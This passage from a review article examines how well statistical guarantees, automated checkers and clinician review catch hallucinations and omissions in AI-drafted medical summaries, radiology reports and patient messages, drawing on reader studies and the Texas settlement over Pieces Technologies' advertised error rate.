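The method guarantees only label agreement, although the paper argues that the guaranteed share of approved reports would match a human expert's reading. Gui and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that CheXbert scores and human evaluation can differ, and they suggest using human judgments as calibration labels instead. A few hundred reports with such judgments might be enough, since 500 reference reports gave good results in their experiments.

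| Method | What the user receives | What the guarantee limits | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of drafts | Several reports | Share of cases without an acceptable report | All 14 labels match |
| Claim removal | A shortened answer | Share of answers that still contain a false claim | Researchers' fact check |
| Report selection | Only the selected reports | Expected share of unacceptable reports among them | At least 12 of 14 labels match |
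| CARE, hallucinations | The full draft with flags | Share of summaries with an unflagged hallucination | GPT-5's support labels |
| CARE, omissions | The full draft and surfaced source sentences | Average share of omissions not surfaced | GPT-5's importance and coverage labels |

### What the guarantees leave open

None of these guarantees covers a particular patient. A 15% limit applies to the average over all documents, so the error rate can be much higher for some groups. Suppose CARE leaves a hallucination unflagged in 8% of ordinary summaries but in 70% of those for patients with unusually complicated records. If one patient in ten has such records, the overall rate is 14.2%, which is within the limit. Risk was also uneven in the actual results for radiology impressions, where CARE missed only 2% of omissions on average but missed all of them in at least 1% of the reports.

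The guarantees also require new documents to resemble the calibration documents. A new note template, patient group or version of the language model can break this condition without any visible sign. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated CARE on the shorter records in the discharge dataset and tested it on the longer ones, 17.5% of summaries contained an unflagged hallucination. Moving omission thresholds from one dataset to another caused less trouble. Only one of 20 transfers exceeded the target, at 15.5%. The thresholds had started well below the target, which left room for the change, but that margin isn't guaranteed elsewhere.

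Even when these conditions hold, CARE's guarantee covers the marks, not the text that ends up in the patient's record. A reviewer can overlook a correct mark or delete a true sentence that was marked by mistake. The limits for hallucinations and omissions are also separate, so if each risk were exactly at its 15% limit, more than 15% of documents could have one problem or the other.

### An advertised rate of 1 in 100,000

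Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff, advertised far lower error rates. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, it claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time.

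The Office of the Texas Attorney General investigated and concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The state settled with Pieces in September 2024. The company denied any wrongdoing and, according to HIPAA Journal, defended its rate. The settlement involved no payment and did not establish the true error rate. Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm, describes it as the first of its kind and notes that it requires clear and conspicuous disclosures about such metrics. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that for five years the company must either explain what its metrics mean or have a third party substantiate them.

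A short calculation shows how much evidence such a claim needs. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the probability of finding no severe hallucination in n randomly chosen summaries would be

(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

To show with 95% confidence that severe hallucinations occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. If they found one, they would need to check about 474,000 in total. Conformal risk control at α = 0.00001 would need at least 99,999 calibration documents, even with no failures among them.

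Fierce Healthcare reports that Pieces had generated 5.4 million summaries, so the company had enough to sample from, but checking them would be difficult. At five minutes each, 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. An automatic checker would be faster, but with errors this rare, nearly all its flags would probably be false alarms, and any severe hallucination it missed would make the product look safer than it is.

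The claim is also unclear without a unit and a definition of "severe". For example, one severe hallucination per 100,000 sentences is about one per 5,900 summaries if each summary has 17 sentences. A hospital can test a weaker claim with far less work. If clinicians check 300 randomly chosen summaries against the records and find no severe hallucinations, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 100 summaries contain one that its reviewers would recognize.

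## Whether clinicians catch the remaining errors

Even a well-calibrated checker only marks possible errors, and its guarantees hold only on average. Hospitals therefore usually have a clinician review and sign each draft before it enters the record. The clinician remains responsible for the text and, if they treated the patient, can also correct mistakes that came from the notes.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes this signature as the usual reassurance offered for ambient scribes. In one telephone consultation from the audit, the clinician said aloud that an examination would normally follow but was impossible by phone. The scribe's note still included a physical examination describing the patient's rash. The clinician could recognize this error immediately, but a later reader would assume the examination had taken place.

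A full review means checking every statement in the draft against the source, then searching the source for important content missing from the draft. If the notes for a hospital stay contain 600 sentences averaging ten words each, reading them once at 250 words a minute takes 24 minutes, about as long as writing a discharge summary by hand. A reviewer in a hurry will rely partly on memory and on whether the draft sounds right.

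Review can still remove many errors. *For the record* cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. But a language model's mistakes may be harder to catch, because they usually fit the sentence, while misheard words often look out of place.

### Planted errors in patient messages

According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

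In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of two thirds of the errors in AI-generated drafts, and only one corrected all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less alert. If so, physicians could miss a larger share of errors in real use, where serious errors are often rarer than 4 in 18 drafts. In the scribe trial by Taylor and colleagues, only about one note in 19 contained an error that the doctor thought could cause serious harm.

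Unlike a summary, however, a reply gives advice, so comparing it with the patient's message would not reveal that its vaccination guidance is outdated. All 20 physicians also worked from drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have missed the child's diabetes when writing their own reply.

Outside experiments, clinicians report checking most drafts but not all. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital. Fifty-six respondents used AI, mostly ChatGPT, for documentation at least weekly. They said they checked an average of 70% of its outputs line by line, and 64% of them had encountered an error that could have affected a patient.

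Users who trusted the tools more checked less, with a correlation of −0.31. Trust may lead people to skip checks, but checking less may also raise trust, because people who rarely check find few errors. Users reported these figures themselves, so the true share of outputs checked may be lower.

### Planted errors in radiology drafts

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) planted errors in drafts of chest CT reports. One radiologist and two residents each reported 20 scans, half starting from a draft and half from the standard template, which describes every organ as normal. GPT-4 made the drafts by inserting findings from the original reports into this template. In half of the cases, it also introduced one to three errors, such as a false finding or an omitted one.

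Another radiologist then looked for clinically significant errors in the signed reports. The paper's averages correspond to 8 errors in the 30 reports that began as drafts and 11 in the 29 that began as templates, a difference that could be due to chance. About 15 of the 30 drafts had at least one planted error, so the readers probably removed a good number of these errors, unless many were too minor to count as clinically significant.

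This result is more encouraging than the one for patient messages, but it comes from only three readers. The drafts were also unusually good, because their correct findings came from a radiologist's report on the same scan. Neither the drafts with planted errors nor those without differed significantly from the template, but with so few reports, these comparisons could have missed even a large effect. Four of the paper's authors worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

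Readers whose only task is to find errors may do better. Corbière and colleagues had two radiologists read each of their altered CT reports without knowing which errors the team had planned.

| Planted errors per report | Errors logged per reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 4.2 |

If the reports in the last three rows contained 1.5, 3.5 and 6 planted errors on average, the radiologists logged about 87%, 77% and 70% as many errors as the team had planted. These percentages only approximate the share of planted errors they caught, because some of the errors they logged may not have been planted. The radiologists were also doing dedicated annotation work, with no patients waiting for their reports.

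### Time saved and errors caught

A draft can save time even if the clinician misses its errors, so researchers need to measure time saved and errors caught separately. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied drafts in live use at a 12-hospital health system. Radiologists could open an AI draft in their usual reporting software within seconds of the X-ray. The team compared 11,980 X-rays reported using drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they began using drafts.

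The table also includes a chest X-ray reader study cited in the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* and a small study of orthopedic visit notes, *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*. The CT times are medians.

| Task | Seconds without draft | Seconds with draft | Quality of the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays in live use | 189 | 160 | No difference in accuracy |
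| Chest CT with simulated drafts | 573 | 435 | No significant difference in errors |
| Chest X-rays in a reader study | 34 | 20 | More cases detected for several findings |
| Orthopedic visit notes | 81 | 55 | – |

Time savings vary between people and tasks. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists wrote reports with and without live text suggestions. Writing time fell by 8% on average, which could be due to chance, and by up to 27% for radiologists who accepted many suggestions. Accepting text quickly saves the most time, but it also makes it easier for errors to enter the report.

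Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations. The analysis suggests that editing an AI draft of a patient message may take longer than writing a reply.

The evidence on accuracy from live use is fairly reassuring. Huang and colleagues had radiologists rate 800 final reports without knowing which had started as generated drafts, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. Radiologists had also edited the drafts considerably, with a median of 31 word edits per 100 generated words for chest X-rays and 63 for other X-rays, though many of these edits may have been stylistic. Later corrections were similarly rare in both groups (17 and 16 reports), but they only cover errors that someone noticed.

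The study was not randomized, and radiologists could choose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts more often for easier images. A comparison group of radiologists who never used drafts did not become faster over the same period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the time saved.

The radiologists could also have missed errors in the drafts and still been as accurate as they were without them. Suppose a radiologist makes ten errors per 100 reports without drafts. If the drafts prevent six of these but introduce six others that the radiologist overlooks, the total stays at ten.

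Drafts can include findings that people miss. In the same health system, the team tested a program that searched the drafts for urgent cases of pneumothorax but did not show its alerts to clinicians. The program flagged a large pneumothorax in a patient whom the emergency department had sent home after a preliminary human reading missed it. A senior radiologist found the mistake six hours later.

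Less experienced readers may benefit most from this kind of help. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported each patient's images, one with an AI draft and one without. Reports based on drafts averaged 4.36 for quality, compared with 4.12 for the others. These scores apply to the reports before a senior radiologist revised both and the hospital issued a final report. They also do not measure how many of the drafts' errors the junior radiologists corrected.

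### Emergency handoff notes

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied the notes that emergency physicians write when they transfer a patient to a hospital ward. A small version of Llama 2, trained on cases from a New York hospital, wrote the narrative parts of the generated notes, and fixed rules filled in data such as test results and medications. Three emergency physicians rated the generated note and the physician's note for each of 50 patients, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

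| Rating | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The safety rating assumed that the model's note would replace the physician's without editing. The study therefore measures the errors left for a reviewer to catch, but it didn't test how many a reviewer would catch. The raters had helped design the system and clean its training data, which makes the model's lower scores more convincing.

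Invented content was rare and posed little or no risk. Missing information and faulty logic were more dangerous. Raters gave a safety score of 2, one step less severe than "life-threatening", in 8.7% of the ratings for missing information and 7.3% of those for faulty logic. They never gave the physicians' notes a 2 in either category. No rater considered any error life-threatening.

### Why a missing fact is hard to notice

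Omissions are harder to check than false statements because they leave the reviewer no text to look up. A reassuring sentence can also hide the omission. The alert program in the X-ray study missed 9 of 33 urgent pneumothoraxes. In eight of these cases, the radiologist described the finding as small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. A reader may pass over "no pneumothorax" because the phrase is so common.

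Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well judge models detect errors. They created pairs of visit notes that differed in a single error and had eight versions of a judge score both notes. The judges gave the faulty note a lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%.

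People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in the patient-message experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But that experiment had only four errors, and the source was a short message the physician had just read, which is much easier to remember in full than 600 sentences of notes. *For the record* concludes from simulation studies of visit notes that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, so the question remains open for longer documents.

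Repetition within a note can also make omissions harder to catch. In the complete notes that Fox and colleagues used, about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. If a draft omits a finding from the examination section but mentions it in the impression, a reader may not notice that the original observation is missing. The two best detection methods in the study also failed in such cases.

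Both methods first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One detected 37% of the notes with an omission and falsely flagged 6% of the complete ones. A clinician could similarly write down the essential facts before opening the draft, but the study tested this approach only on models.

### Source links, highlights and displayed labels

Some systems link each statement to its source so that the reviewer does not have to search the whole record. However, *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) warns that readers often treat the presence of a citation as proof, and that busy professionals may not have time to open it. The paper tests a different aid, in which the model quotes the supporting words in its text. The test uses answers to clinical questions, with a judge model in place of a human reader, so it cannot show whether clinicians would catch more errors.

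An exact quotation can still be out of date, like the 66-year-old woman's old metformin dose. Neither links nor quotations can reveal an omission.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports with charts of the patient's data beside the text. The paper concludes that this layout helped them find information, but they rated it only 5.08 out of 10, where 5 represents their usual practice. Review took as long as before because the physicians were still responsible for the whole report and had to check all of it.

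Highlighting doubtful sentences could direct attention to likely errors, but it could also make the rest of the text look safe. In CARE's review study, clinicians corrected flagged hallucinations no more often than unflagged ones. Acosta and colleagues used software that highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct, so false findings stood out but sentences that missed an abnormality did not.

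A label-conditioned system could also show the radiologist its predicted labels as a short list to check before reading the draft. But the generator tends to follow even wrong labels, so the radiologist may take agreement between a label and the text as confirmation when both come from the same prediction.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, shows that a displayed category can strongly influence experts. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale and saw a suggested rating for each, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

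| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review cautions against applying these numbers directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the AI system and chose its error rate. The radiologists also rated a single category rather than editing a report. Still, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Showing predicted labels only after radiologists have recorded their own reading would probably reduce the labels' influence, but a draft would then save less time.
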